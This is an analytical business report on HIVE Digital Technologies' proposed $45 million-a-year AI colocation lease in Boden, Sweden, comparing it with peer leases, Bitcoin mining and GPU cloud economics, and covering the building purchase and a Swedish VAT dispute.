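# HIVE's plan to earn $45 million a year from an AI data center in Boden, Sweden

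## What HIVE said about Boden, and when

HIVE Digital Technologies, a Bitcoin mining company, wants to convert a 32-megawatt data center in Boden, a town in northern Sweden, and lease it to another company for artificial intelligence (AI) computing. HIVE expects about $45 million a year in rent from the lease, which could run for up to 10 years. It has not named the customer but describes it as a Swedish technology company with an investment-grade rating, which means that credit rating agencies think it unlikely to default. According to Basis Desk's *HIVE Eyes $45M Annual Revenue from Sweden AI Data Center* (2026), the two companies were still negotiating on 10 November 2026 and had signed only a letter from June that binds neither of them to the lease.

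### The company

HIVE, founded in 2017, runs data centers in Canada, Sweden and Paraguay, and its shares trade in Toronto and on Nasdaq. It says it was the first listed company to mine digital assets with green energy (HIVE Digital Technologies, 2026). Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner receives newly issued coins. A miner's income therefore depends on the price of Bitcoin and the number of competing machines, while its largest running cost is electricity.

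HIVE's subsidiary BUZZ High Performance Computing (BUZZ HPC) runs its AI business. It owns graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train and run AI models, and rents out time on them. This business is growing but still small. Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026) reported that HIVE took in $84.9 million in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, with about $76 million from mining and $8.8 million from high-performance computing. (HIVE calls this its second quarter of fiscal 2027 because its financial year ends in March.) Computing revenue rose 71% from a year earlier. Mining revenue fell 7.4%, even though HIVE produced 1,070 bitcoin, up from 718, because the average price dropped from $114,382 to $71,003. HIVE also spent $45.6 million on electricity, wrote $31.2 million off the value of its mining machines and made a net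 loss of $78.7 million for the quarter.

The Boden rent of $45 million a year would average a little over $11 million a quarter, more than HIVE's whole high-performance computing business brought in between July and September.

HIVE has worked in Boden since 2018, at first using GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that has since stopped using mining. Aydin Kilic, HIVE's chief executive, told analysts in August that the company had mined with 130,000 GPUs in those years and had made up almost 6% of the Ethereum network at its peak. HIVE later mined Bitcoin in Boden. Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026) reported on 30 June that the company had decided to end Bitcoin mining there.

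### Space, power and paper

HIVE would sell colocation at Boden, which means it would provide a building with power and cooling, and the customer would bring its own computers. BUZZ HPC's existing business is GPU cloud, in which the provider owns the chips and the customer pays for computing time.

Under an agreement from June 2026, HIVE is a colocation tenant of the telecommunications company Bell Canada and a cloud provider to the Canadian AI developer Cohere. Bell supplies the data center, HIVE installs 2,304 Nvidia GPUs in it, and Cohere uses the computing power. In Boden, HIVE would have Bell's role and supply the data center to a tenant.

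The difference explains why far fewer chips can bring in more money than the whole Boden site. The Cohere contract is worth $225 million over three years, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Digital Reports $79.1 Million Q1 Revenue as GPU Cloud Services Scale*, or $75 million a year from 2,304 GPUs. The Boden site is meant to hold up to 10,000 GPUs and earn $45 million a year. But a cloud provider has to buy the chips out of what it earns. In HIVE Digital Technologies' *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Kilic put the cost of another cluster, of roughly 2,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, at about $185 million including networking. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost about $900 million. In Boden, the customer would pay for the chips and bear the risk that they lose their value early.

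Almost every account of the deal gives two power figures. The utility load, which is all the power the site can draw from the grid, is 32 megawatts. HIVE plans for about 25 megawatts of that to be critical IT load, the part available to the customer's computers. The remaining 7 megawatts or so run the building, mainly its cooling. HIVE's rent depends on the critical IT load. The 10,000 GPUs fit that load reasonably well, since Kilic's rule of thumb is 5 megawatts for a cluster of 2,000.

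A letter of intent is a signed statement of the terms that two parties hope to agree on. It gives both sides a reason to spend money on engineers and lawyers, but in this case either can still walk away. The definitive lease is the contract that would oblige the customer to pay rent. HIVE had still not signed one more than four months after the June announcement, but some coverage has confused the two documents. Shortly after the announcement, Simply Wall St's *HIVE Digital Technologies (TSX:HIVE) Signs 10 Year Sweden Lease And Lifts Notes* wrongly told investors that HIVE had signed a 10-year lease for the site.

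The $45 million is annualized revenue, which HIVE abbreviates to ARR and which means revenue at a given rate extended over a full year. For a business that is already running, HIVE calculates ARR from current daily, weekly or quarterly revenue, as Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud* explained, and it warns that cancellations, discounts or downgrades can make the real figure different. In August, for example, its GPUs were earning about $97,000 a day, or $35 million a year. Boden has no AI rent to annualize, so its $45 million is planned capacity multiplied by an indicative price.

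### From June to November

HIVE had plans for AI in Boden before there was any letter. W.Media's *HIVE Digital upgrades AI Cloud infrastructure in Sweden* (2025) reports that in October 2025 HIVE announced it would convert a data center there into a liquid-cooled facility for 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, with construction to begin before the end of that year. HIVE planned to run the facility as its own cloud business. By Kilic's rule of thumb, the facility would have needed about 5 megawatts, so the plan covered either part of the 32-megawatt site, which HIVE calls Big Boden, or the company's other site in the town.

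The 2026 sequence starts with the sale of the Big Boden building, where HIVE was a tenant. The owner was Bodens Utvecklings AB, the municipality's development company. The Municipality of Boden's *Green light for continued AI investment in Boden* (2026), published on Thursday 18 June, says the municipal council approved the sale to HIVE on Monday 15 June. Accounts of the deal tend to date the vote to 18 June, when the two parties made it public. HIVE Digital Technologies' own announcement described a move from tenant to owner, and said further down that the purchase still depended on customary closing conditions. It didn't mention a customer or any rent. Kilic later called the approval the catalyst for the whole project, because it made the site a candidate for conversion to colocation.

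A week later, on 25 June, HIVE announced the letter of intent. Most of what outsiders know about the deal dates from that day. The agreement was non-binding, with a term of up to 10 years, and covered about 25 megawatts of critical IT load and up to 10,000 GB300 GPUs. The prospective tenant was an unnamed investment-grade Swedish technology company that had chosen the site after technical checks and visits. HIVE gave no revenue figure. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease as It Seeks $100 Million Note* (2026) reported that HIVE spoke only of "significant annual recurring revenue" if the parties reached a definitive agreement. The same day, HIVE said it would seek at least $100 million from investors, partly to buy GPUs and develop data centers, so it had some reason to show them a prospective tenant.

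The $45 million figure first appeared in mid-August, with HIVE's results for the June quarter, which were published on 15 August (HIVE Digital Technologies, *HIVE Reports Q1 2027 Revenue of $79.1 Million*, 2026). In its coverage of the results, Pulse 2.0 reported that the letter of intent could represent that amount in annual revenue. Two days after the results were published, Kilic told analysts that the letter was for "$45 million ARR" and that HIVE had announced it in June. The June announcement did not include the $45 million figure.

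Kilic also said twice during the presentation on that call that HIVE hoped to announce the signed lease before the end of September. HIVE would then disclose the lease's length and total value. Kilic was more careful when Mike Grondahl, an analyst at the investment bank Northland, asked what was left to settle. The two sides had passed a draft back and forth and were fine-tuning it, Kilic said, and would love to give an update "sometime in September" but did not want to name an exact day. Kilic added that a data center builder had been working on the project for nine months and had completed what the transcript calls a fit test. If so, the technical planning began around November 2025, well before the letter.

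September ended without a lease. The next account is a Basis Desk article from 10 November, after HIVE had reported its September quarter. According to the article, the lease was still non-binding, with deposits, termination rights and other final terms open, and Kilic explained the delay by saying that good terms mattered more than a quick announcement. This second-hand summary of the November call is much less reliable than HIVE's own words on the August call, because software writes Basis Desk's articles from other outlets' reporting, in this case an article in the cryptocurrency publication Decrypt. However, nothing in the summary conflicts with what HIVE had said before.

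The $45 million in that article's headline was already three months old, though a reader could take it for new. The 25 megawatts and the 10,000 GPUs dated from June. The new information in November was that a consultant working for a lender had inspected the site, which suggests that at least one lender was taking the project seriously, and that HIVE would borrow for the project only once it had a definitive contract. The one date the company had set for the lease had also passed by then.

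The stated lease length also became more definite over time. HIVE's letter covered a lease of *up to* 10 years, and in August Kilic declined to give the length before signing. By November the summary described "a 10-year colocation deal". HIVE has not given a total value for the contract. Multiplying $45 million by ten gives $450 million, but this assumes the longest lease under discussion and an indicative rent.

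The customer's identity also remains vague. In August Kilic referred to "an investment-grade Swedish offtaker as well as a telco company". An offtaker is a customer that commits to taking capacity. The remark could mean that the customer is a telecommunications company, or that a second company is involved in the deal.

### What has to happen before the first rent

Between the June letter and a payment from the customer lie several steps, most of which depend on the one before:

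1. HIVE completes its purchase of the building from Bodens Utvecklings AB. The council's approval removed the political obstacle, and the closing conditions remained.
2. HIVE and the customer settle the price and the other open terms, and sign the definitive lease.
3. HIVE raises the money for the conversion, which it expects to cost about $200 million. It may do so by issuing corporate bonds.
4. Contractors rebuild the site. They have to install liquid cooling for the GB300 chips and bring the building up to Tier III, a standard under which technicians can service any part of a data center without shutting down the computers.
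5. The customer installs its GPUs, and the rent begins on whatever date the lease sets.
6. HIVE reports the rent as revenue in its quarterly accounts. Only then can an outsider compare the $45 million with money received.

Signing the lease holds up more of the project than any other step. HIVE does not intend to borrow until it has a lease, and without the loan it would have to find the money for the conversion elsewhere. The company can do some work early, as it did with the design, but each month of delay in the negotiations is likely to delay completion by a month.

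By August, HIVE had not told analysts how far away that end is. On the same call, Kilic gave a schedule for a much larger project near Toronto, with power at the end of 2027 and computing in early 2028. Kilic called Boden the furthest along of the sites that HIVE plans to convert, but the only date given for it was the one for the lease.

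## What 25 megawatts can earn

Landlords of AI data centers usually charge a monthly rent for each kilowatt of critical IT load. On HIVE Digital Technologies' August call, Kilic put the rate at Boden at about $150, and the headline figure follows from that:

25,000 kilowatts × $150 × 12 months = $45 million a year

The planned $45 million a year comes to $1.8 million for each of the 25 megawatts. A customer leasing data center capacity normally pays for what it has reserved, whether its computers are busy or idle, so HIVE's rent would not rise and fall with monthly demand for AI.

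### How far the figure can move

Each $10 change in the monthly rate per kilowatt changes the yearly rent by $3 million. At $120, HIVE would take in $36 million a year. The customer is Swedish, and if the lease sets the rent in kronor or euros, HIVE's income in dollars would also depend on the exchange rate.

The 25 megawatts could also shrink. If cooling and other equipment needed 9 of the site's 32 megawatts instead of about 7, the customer could rent only 23, and the rent would fall to $41.4 million a year.

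Leasing half the space would bring in $22.5 million a year. HIVE is negotiating with one customer for all 25 megawatts, so this would probably happen only if the customer scaled back or moved in gradually. Gradual move-ins are common. The Bitcoin miner Riot Platforms agreed in January to supply the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) with 25 megawatts in Texas and planned to deliver it in phases between January and May, according to TheEnergyMag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026). If HIVE handed over half of Boden at the start and the rest six months later, it would earn about $34 million in the first year.

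A six-month delay to the whole project would cut first-year revenue by $22.5 million. Whether HIVE recovered that money would depend on the lease. If the lease runs for a fixed number of years from the day the customer moves in, HIVE collects the same total later, and its main loss is the extra interest it pays on its loans. If the lease has a fixed end date, HIVE never collects the $22.5 million.

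### What HIVE would pay out of the rent

HIVE's profit from the $45 million could vary widely depending on who pays to run the building. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the rent plus property tax, insurance and upkeep and, in a data center, usually the electricity too. Under a gross lease, the landlord pays some or all of these costs out of the rent.

Hut 8, another Bitcoin miner that now develops AI data centers, shows how little a landlord can spend under triple-net terms. In May, Hut 8 (2026) announced a triple-net lease for 352 megawatts at Beacon Point, its Texas campus. By July it had leased 949 megawatts for a total of $26.6 billion, and Hut 8 (2026) expected the leases to produce more than $1.75 billion a year in net operating income. Net operating income is rent minus the costs of running the property, before interest, income tax and depreciation. Spread over 15 years,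 $26.6 billion is about $1.77 billion a year, so Hut 8 would keep nearly 99% of the rent as net operating income.

Riot keeps less of what AMD pays. The contract is worth $311 million over 10 years, or $31.1 million a year. Particle.news' *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site* put Riot's net operating income from it at roughly $25 million a year. Riot therefore seems to spend about $6 million a year, or a fifth of the rent, on running 25 megawatts. The contract is a "lease and services agreement", which fits with Riot doing some of the work itself.

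HIVE has not said which arrangement would apply at Boden. Kilic compared the $150 with rents in "some primary U.S. markets". The comparison makes most sense if the terms are similar, but this is weak evidence that they are.

Electricity matters most here. A site that draws 32 megawatts around the clock uses about 280,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost $14 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Kilic used that price to illustrate HIVE's mining margins and did not give one for Boden, but it is close to what the company seems to pay on average. HIVE's electricity bill for the September quarter was $45.6 million, or about 4.7 cents per kilowatt-hour if the 440 megawatts it had in operation in August ran without interruption.

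With these figures, HIVE's yearly operating income from a rent of $45 million would be roughly:

- $44 million if the customer pays for almost everything, as at Hut 8;
- $39 million if HIVE has running costs like Riot's;
- $25 million if HIVE has those costs and also pays for the electricity.

A landlord that pays for power also takes the risk that the price goes up. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the last of these figures would drop to about $11 million. An outsider who reads the signed lease, or a summary of it, can tell who bears this risk by looking for the words "triple-net" or a clause that passes the electricity bill to the customer.

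### What other miners charge

Kilic's $150 can be checked against leases other miners have signed. Companies rarely publish a monthly rate, but most publish the contract's total value, its length and the critical IT load. Dividing the value by the number of months and kilowatts gives the average monthly rent per kilowatt.

Five leases from Riot and Hut 8 allow this calculation. Besides its AMD contract, Riot has leased 191 megawatts at the same Texas campus to a "frontier AI lab" for 20 years and $9.1 billion, according to its law firm Foley & Lardner's announcement, *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*. Hut 8 has signed two leases with one tenant at Beacon Point, each for 352 megawatts and about $9.8 billion. It also has an earlier $7 billion lease, which The Block's *Bitcoin miner HIVE inks five-year $350 million AI cloud contract* (2026) linked to a partnership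 with the AI company Anthropic and the cloud provider Fluidstack. Subtracting Beacon Point from Hut 8's totals leaves 245 megawatts for that lease, and the company's yearly income figures imply that it also runs for about 15 years.

The starting rent on a long lease is usually lower than the average, because the rent usually rises each year. At Beacon Point it rises 3% a year, according to Parameter's *Hut 8 (HUT) Stock Soars 37% on Massive $9.8B Texas AI*. Parameter is a weak source for this, but 3% is a common figure and also fits Riot's numbers. Riot's AMD contract would be worth roughly $1 billion if AMD used all three of its five-year extensions. Over those 25 years, a flat rent would total $778 million, while a rent rising 3% a year would total $989 million. The AI lab's lease also fits a 3% yearly increase, which would produce the roughly $16.1 billion it would be worth with two five-year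 extensions. A flat rent would produce less than $13.7 billion.

For each average rent, the last column of this table gives the starting rent that would produce that average with increases of 3% a year.

| Lease | Critical IT load | Years | Contract value | Average rent per kilowatt-month | Starting rent at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot, to AMD | 25 MW | 10 | $311 million | $104 | $90 |
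| Hut 8, Beacon Point, first lease | 352 MW | 15 | $9.8 billion | $155 | $125 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, second lease | 352 MW | 15 | $9.8 billion | $155 | $125 |
| Hut 8, earlier lease | 245 MW | about 15 | $7.0 billion | $159 | $128 |
| Riot, to an AI lab | 191 MW | 20 | $9.1 billion | $199 | $148 |

HIVE has not said whether its $150 is an average over the whole lease or the rent in the first year. If it is an average, it is slightly below what Hut 8 gets and well below the AI lab's rent. If it is the first-year rent, it is higher than the starting rent in all five leases. The word "annualized" suggests a first-year rent, but it could also describe a contract's total value divided by its length in years.

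Whether $45 million is the average rent or the first year's rent changes HIVE's early income by several million dollars a year. Suppose the lease runs for 10 years and the rent rises 3% a year. If $45 million is the average, HIVE would collect about $39 million in the first year. If $45 million is the first year's rent, the lease would bring in about $516 million in total. Once HIVE publishes the lease's total value and length, readers can calculate the average annual rent. A total of around $450 million over 10 years, with yearly increases, would mean that the rent starts below $45 million.

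### Is Boden more like AMD's lease or the larger ones?

The AMD contract matches Boden in size and length and has by far the lowest rent of the five. At AMD's average rate, Boden would earn about $31 million a year.

There are some reasons to expect more than that at Boden. AMD was the first large tenant on Riot's campus, and a landlord with no record in the business may have to offer a low price to get one. Riot also had plenty of capacity to sell later, since the contract gave AMD options on up to 200 megawatts. The approach seems to have worked. AMD had doubled its space to 50 megawatts by the end of April (Oladimeji, 2026, *AMD Expands Texas Data Center Lease With Riot by 25MW*), and Riot later leased space to the AI lab at a much higher rent. HIVE has no spare power at Big Boden to offer a growing customer, so it has less reason to discount now in the hope of a larger deal later.

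The buildings also differ in cost. Riot's retrofit for AMD was to cost $89.8 million, or about $3.6 million per megawatt, while HIVE expects to spend around $8 million per megawatt at Boden. A more expensive building may be worth more to a customer, but HIVE needs a higher rent to earn the same return on it. Riot's annual operating income would be about 28% of its retrofit cost. Boden's would be between 19% and 22% of its cost, even at $150, if the customer paid for the electricity.

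The larger leases are an imperfect guide as well. They are in the United States, where much of the demand for AI data centers comes from, and Hut 8 says that investment-grade companies rent or guarantee all of its contracted space. HIVE also describes its customer as investment-grade, so the tenant's credit alone would not justify a much lower rent. The effect of location is harder to estimate because none of the five leases is in Europe. Northern Sweden's cold climate helps with cooling, but the region is far from most users. The sample is also small, with only two landlords.

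HIVE's own plans imply a rate below $150. On the August call, Kilic set a target of $500 million a year from 325 megawatts of colocation at HIVE's sites in Canada and Sweden, which works out at $128 per kilowatt-month. Kilic mentioned rates of $150 for a site in New Brunswick and about $160 for the large project near Toronto, but the 325 megawatts would bring in $585 million if all of it earned $150. HIVE may have allowed for some empty space, or the transcript may have a number wrong. At $128, Boden would earn about $38 million a year.

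On this evidence, a rent of $150 is possible but near the top of what a site like Boden could expect in its first year. A range of $31 million to $45 million a year seems more realistic than $45 million alone.

### What mining would earn on the same site

HIVE decided to stop mining Bitcoin at Boden in June, and a rough calculation shows why.

Miners measure their computing power in hashes, the guesses that their machines make in the competition for new coins. A petahash per second is a quadrillion guesses every second. In August, one petahash per second earned about $31 a day, a figure known as the hash price. Efficiency determines how many petahashes a site can run. HIVE improved its machines from 17.5 to 16.7 joules per terahash in the quarter that ended in December 2025, according to MarketBeat's *HIVE Digital Technologies Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. (A terahash is a thousandth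 of a petahash.) At 17 joules per terahash, one petahash per second uses 17 kilowatts, so 32 megawatts could support about 1,880 of them:

1,880 petahashes × $31 × 365 days = about $21 million a year

The hash price does not seem to have changed much since. The Energy Mag reported that HIVE earned $72.1 million in the June quarter from an average of 24,000 petahashes per second. That is about $33 a day per petahash. In the September quarter, mining revenue was about $826,000 a day. If HIVE ran between 24,000 and 25,300 petahashes, the range Kilic gave in August, it earned $33 to $34 a day per petahash. At $33, the Boden site would bring in nearly $23 million a year.

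Electricity at 5 cents would cost $14 million, leaving about $7 million of the August figure. That is a margin of 34%, just under the 36% to 40% that Kilic gave for HIVE's mining as a whole. When the hash price fell to $27 for a week or two earlier in the year, the site would have earned only about $4.5 million a year after electricity. At the August figure, mining at Boden would stop covering its electricity if power cost more than about 7.6 cents.

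The $7 million also has to pay for the machines. Last year HIVE imported about $250 million of mining equipment to Paraguay, where it built 300 megawatts of capacity. At that cost per megawatt, new equipment for Boden would come to around $27 million. HIVE writes off its mining machines over two years, so it would deduct over $13 million a year and make a loss. Using machines that HIVE already owns would improve the result, but it can move those to Paraguay, where Kilic says power is very cheap.

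Mining still has advantages. A miner needs no tenant or lease and can start earning within weeks of plugging in its machines. It also gains if the price of Bitcoin rises. But the hash price would have to more than double, to about $66, for mining at Boden to bring in $45 million a year, and HIVE would still have to pay for the electricity.

### What GPU cloud would earn

HIVE could also run a GPU cloud at Boden, as it planned in October 2025. The best guide to what this would earn is a contract BUZZ HPC signed in August. The Block reported that an unnamed investment-grade customer would pay $350 million over five years to use 2,016 GB300 GPUs, the same type HIVE wants to house at Boden. The equipment costs about $185 million, and the customer pays a deposit of about $35 million.

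The contract brings in $70 million a year from about 5 megawatts, or $14 million per megawatt. This is a yearly figure, although Kilic called it monthly on the call. Colocation earns $1.8 million per megawatt, so cloud revenue per megawatt is almost eight times as high. The gap in price per GPU is similar. The cloud customer pays about $4 an hour for each GPU, while the Boden customer would pay about 51 cents in rent if it installed 10,000 GPUs, not counting the cost of the chips.

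Most of the extra revenue goes toward paying for those chips. Kilic expects earnings before interest, tax and depreciation (EBITDA) of 75% to 80% of the contract's revenue, or $52.5 million to $56 million a year. That excludes depreciation of the chips, which is the largest cost. Kilic told analysts that the GPUs would pay for themselves in about three years and return roughly 1.6 times their cost over the contract. At Kilic's margins, the payback would take 3.3 to 3.5 years and the return would be 1.4 to 1.5 times their cost. That is still a profit, but HIVE would also have to pay interest. In October, BUZZ HPC borrowed about $129 million at 9% for AI computing, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Secures Approximately $129 Million at 9.0% Fixed-Rate Financing* (2026).

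HIVE also has not yet achieved such margins. Chris Brendler, an analyst at the investment bank Rosenblatt, noted that the gross margin of HIVE's computing business was about 44% in the June quarter. At that margin, the new contract would produce $154 million in gross profit over five years, less than the cost of the equipment. Kilic replied that the margin is low because the fleet is small and has many old chips, some of which rent for 40 cents an hour, and that it should improve as newer chips arrive. This is plausible, since many of a cloud business's costs do not grow with each new cluster. The first results will come after the cluster has run for a full quarter.

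Cloud prices can also change a lot within the life of a chip. Kilic said HIVE had rented out Nvidia B200 GPUs, an earlier model, for $2.90 an hour, while another miner, IREN, had charged about $2.20 six to nine months before. (The transcript has "$290", evidently missing the decimal point.) Prices were rising at the time, but they could be lower by the time HIVE's three-to-five-year contracts run out. Old chips may, however, last longer than critics expect. HIVE still rents out the A40 GPUs it ordered in 2021.

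Filling Boden with GPUs would take five clusters of this kind. They would earn $350 million a year if HIVE could find customers for all of them on the same terms. The equipment would cost about $925 million, on top of the $200 million for the building.

### Short of money or short of power

| Use of the site | Revenue a year | Operating profit a year, before wear on equipment | New investment |
|---|---|---|---|
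| Mining | $21 million | $7 million | about $27 million for new machines |
| Colocation | $45 million | $39–44 million, if the customer pays for power | about $200 million |
| GPU cloud | $350 million | $260–280 million | about $1.1 billion |

The GPU cloud figures assume that HIVE would earn the same margins in a building it owns as Kilic expects in Canada, where HIVE rents its space from Bell.

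The best use depends on what a company has least of. One way to compare the uses is to spread each investment evenly over the length of its contract and subtract the yearly amount from the yearly profit. For the August cloud contract, the $185 million investment comes to $37 million a year for five years. That leaves HIVE with $15 million to $19 million a year before interest and tax, an annual return of 8% to 10% on the investment. For colocation at Boden, the $200 million investment comes to $20 million a year for 10 years, which leaves $19 million to $24 million a year, or about 10% to 12%.

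Colocation does at least as well as cloud per dollar invested, but cloud earns far more per megawatt, at $3.1 million to $3.8 million a year against less than $1 million. A company with plenty of money but only one small site should therefore lean toward cloud to get more out of power it cannot replace, while a company with many sites and little money should lean toward colocation to get the most from each dollar.

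This comparison probably undervalues colocation slightly, since a converted building should be useful for longer than 10 years, while GPUs lose much of their value in five. It also depends on the customer at Boden paying for the power. If HIVE paid for it, colocation would leave only about $5 million a year, a return of 2% to 3%, and cloud would be the better choice even for a company short of money.

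Kilic also made the case for cloud using the prices that investors pay for other companies. At those prices, a megawatt of colocation would add about $18 million to HIVE's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus debt, minus cash), and a megawatt of cloud would add about $50 million. But these figures exclude the cost of building each megawatt. Subtracting $37 million per megawatt for chips leaves a gain of about $13 million for cloud, and subtracting $8 million for converting a building leaves about $10 million for colocation. Kilic acknowledged that cloud was "a lot more challenging" and needed more capital.

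Money limits HIVE more than power does. It told analysts in August that it had 440 megawatts in operation and another 420 megawatts planned. At the closing price of $1.81 that Basis Desk reported for 9 November, the 271 million shares that existed at the end of June were worth about $490 million, a little over half of what the chips for Boden would cost. HIVE normally pays at least 20% of the price of a cluster and borrows the rest. For five clusters, 20% would be $185 million, almost all of the $208 million in cash it held at the end of June. It also has other plans for its money. Basis Desk reported that HIVE expects to spend up to $493 million on AI computing over 36 months and had spent $145.3 million of that by the time it filed its September accounts.

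Colocation also gives HIVE some protection that a cloud provider lacks. A customer that has installed more than $900 million of its own chips in the building would lose a lot by leaving, and $45 million a year is a small price to keep them running. But relying on a single customer would leave HIVE vulnerable.

In theory, HIVE could keep 5 megawatts for its own cluster and lease out the other 20. The site would then earn about $106 million a year, and HIVE would have to spend an extra $185 million on equipment. But the letter of intent covers all 25 megawatts, and Kilic said in August that Big Boden was reserved for colocation.

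## Buying the building and facing the Swedish tax claim

HIVE needed to own the Boden building before converting it made sense. It has rented the site since 2018, and the planned conversion would cost many times what the building is worth. As a tenant, HIVE would have spent most of that money on cooling and power equipment that its landlord might keep when the lease ended. It also could not have offered a lender a mortgage on the building. The AI customer would have been a subtenant, and its right to stay for 10 years would have depended on HIVE's own lease. Kilic still seemed to be thinking of a sublease on HIVE's August call, referring to "the sublease for Big Boden" before switching to "lease".

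Ownership also ties HIVE more closely to a country where it is losing a large tax case. The Swedish Tax Agency has denied two HIVE subsidiaries refunds of value-added tax (VAT) and wants them to repay earlier refunds. HIVE has recorded a liability of $84.7 million, equal to nearly two years of the rent it expects from Boden.

### Eight years in a hangar

HIVE started in Boden by converting a hangar into a data center, according to Boden Municipality's *Data Center Makes AI Push in Boden* (2025). In 2021 the company invested $66 million in new equipment, including GPUs for its Swedish subsidiary, Bikupa Datacenter. Big Boden was the center of HIVE's Ethereum mining.

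That business ended in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people put up their own coins as a deposit and confirm transactions. HIVE moved some of its newer GPUs into cloud computing and used the power at Boden to mine Bitcoin instead. GPUs are no good for mining Bitcoin, so HIVE had to bring another set of machines into Sweden. The tax dispute is mainly about the VAT on those machines.

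The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Miner HIVE Set to Acquire Another Site in Sweden* (2023) reported that HIVE was buying a data center near its existing ones to house new Bitcoin miners. The data center was originally built under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program. The purchase did not include Big Boden, which the municipality continued to own.

### The sale

The Municipality of Boden values the property, which includes Hangar 326, at about SEK 105 million, or roughly $11 million. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Wins Approval to Buy 32 MW Sweden Data Center* notes that HIVE did not disclose the financial terms, so the price may be different. If it is close to the valuation, the building will cost HIVE about a twentieth as much as the conversion, and less than three months of the expected rent.

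It is unclear whether the sale has closed. In its June announcement, HIVE Digital Technologies promised further details as the transaction progressed but did not list the remaining conditions. In August, Frank Holmes, HIVE's executive chairman, showed analysts a picture of the data center "that we bought". Later on the same call, Kilic said HIVE had "just got approval to buy". Kilic's wording fits the June announcement better, but neither gave a closing date. Anyone can settle this by checking Sweden's land register, since a buyer has three months to apply for registration as the new owner.

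In its announcement, the municipality said that HIVE had long wanted to own the building so that it could invest in it, and that the sale would help an established company grow in a sector the town expects to become more important. Béatrice Öman, who leads the municipal government, called the purchase a strong endorsement of Boden as a place for advanced technology. The announcement includes no job figures or vote count and mentions no objections, but the municipality owns the seller and had little reason to publicize any.

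HIVE has tried to build goodwill in Boden. In 2022 it bought 10-year naming rights to the town's ice arena, according to Boden Municipality's *International company secures naming rights to Boden ice arena* (2022), and it sponsors 12 youth hockey teams. It also says it has invested more than SEK 960 million in the region, but that sum includes purchases of renewable electricity, which most people would call a running cost rather than an investment.

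The town also hopes to use heat from the data center, but this was apparently still only an idea in 2026. Boden Municipality's *Large-scale greenhouse cultivation in smart industrial symbiosis* (2023) described a planned greenhouse of up to 10,000 square meters that would use HIVE's surplus heat. The food technology company Agtira had a contract worth up to SEK 285 million for the greenhouse and a letter of intent with Bikupa for the heat. The municipality's 2026 announcement does not mention the greenhouse. It says that HIVE, together with the town and RISE, a Swedish research institute, is exploring ways to reuse heat.

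### Power and the electricity tax

Holmes said the building came with "long-term power contracts". HIVE Digital Technologies' *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts for the year to March 2026, describes an agreement that fixes the price of the electricity used each month at the sites of Bikupa Datacenter and its sister company, Bikupa Datacenter 2. The note doesn't give the price or the end date. A price fixed for only the next year or two would be much less useful to a 10-year tenant than one fixed for the whole lease.

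The grid connection, which gives HIVE the right to draw up to 32 megawatts, matters even more than the electricity price set by a power contract. HIVE has to make sure the company that buys the building gets both the connection and the contract.

Sweden's electricity tax adds to the cost. The government abolished the reduced rate for data centers from 1 July 2023, arguing that Sweden might need the electricity for industries that employ more people and that a higher tax could make data centers more efficient. The first argument applies to AI as much as to mining, but Boden's council evidently gave it less weight than the government did.

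HIVE said that the change added about SEK 0.30 per kilowatt-hour at its Swedish sites, according to The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI*. If Big Boden drew its full 32 megawatts all year, that would come to:

280 million kilowatt-hours × SEK 0.30 = SEK 84 million, or about $8.7 million a year

Sweden revises the tax regularly, so the current amount will differ somewhat. Under a triple-net lease, the customer would pay it. If HIVE had to pay it, the tax alone would take almost a fifth of the $45 million. Power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour before tax would cost about 8 cents with it, more than HIVE could have afforded for Bitcoin mining at Boden in August.

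### How VAT refunds turned into a debt

A business that sells taxable goods or services can reclaim the VAT it pays on purchases, called input VAT. If its customers are companies abroad, it usually charges them no Swedish VAT, so it can be due a refund. These refunds are large for a company that buys a lot of hardware. At Sweden's standard rate of 25%, the VAT on $66 million of equipment would be $16.5 million.

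A company can reclaim VAT only if it sells something to somebody. According to the Tax Agency's guidance, miners don't, because they receive new coins from the Bitcoin network and no identifiable customer buys a service from them. The agency applies similar reasoning to transaction fees when the payer and the miner cannot identify each other. In the agency's view, mining falls outside the VAT system, so a miner charges no VAT on its income and cannot reclaim any on its machines.

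HIVE was one of many targets of the tax agency, which published the results of its investigations into cryptocurrency data centers in 2024. According to The Energy Mag's *Sweden Demands $90M from Crypto Miners in Allegedly Evaded Tax* (2024), the agency described a typical arrangement in which a data center named foreign companies as its clients and falsely claimed that its machines did work that qualified for VAT deductions. The agency also admitted that it had struggled to establish what the data centers were actually doing. FXStreet's *Sweden demands $90M in outstanding tax from crypto miners* (2024) reported that the agency's claims for 2020 to 2023 came to SEK 932 million in VAT and about SEK 58 million in surcharges. Of ten companies whose appeals a court had reviewed, eight lost, one won in part and one won completely, which suggests that a company could win with the right facts.

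HIVE's own case developed over three and a half years:

1. On 28 December 2022, the agency issued its first decision against Bikupa. It issued one against Bikupa 2 in February 2023. HIVE appealed both within weeks.
2. The agency kept issuing decisions until March 2026. By then they covered December 2020 to June 2025 for Bikupa and April 2021 to December 2025 for Bikupa 2, and they totaled SEK 765.6 million.
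3. The Administrative Court ruled against HIVE, and so did the Court of Appeal.
4. On 20 July 2026, HIVE asked the Supreme Administrative Court for permission to appeal. Its own Swedish lawyers advised that the chance of a favorable outcome was remote.
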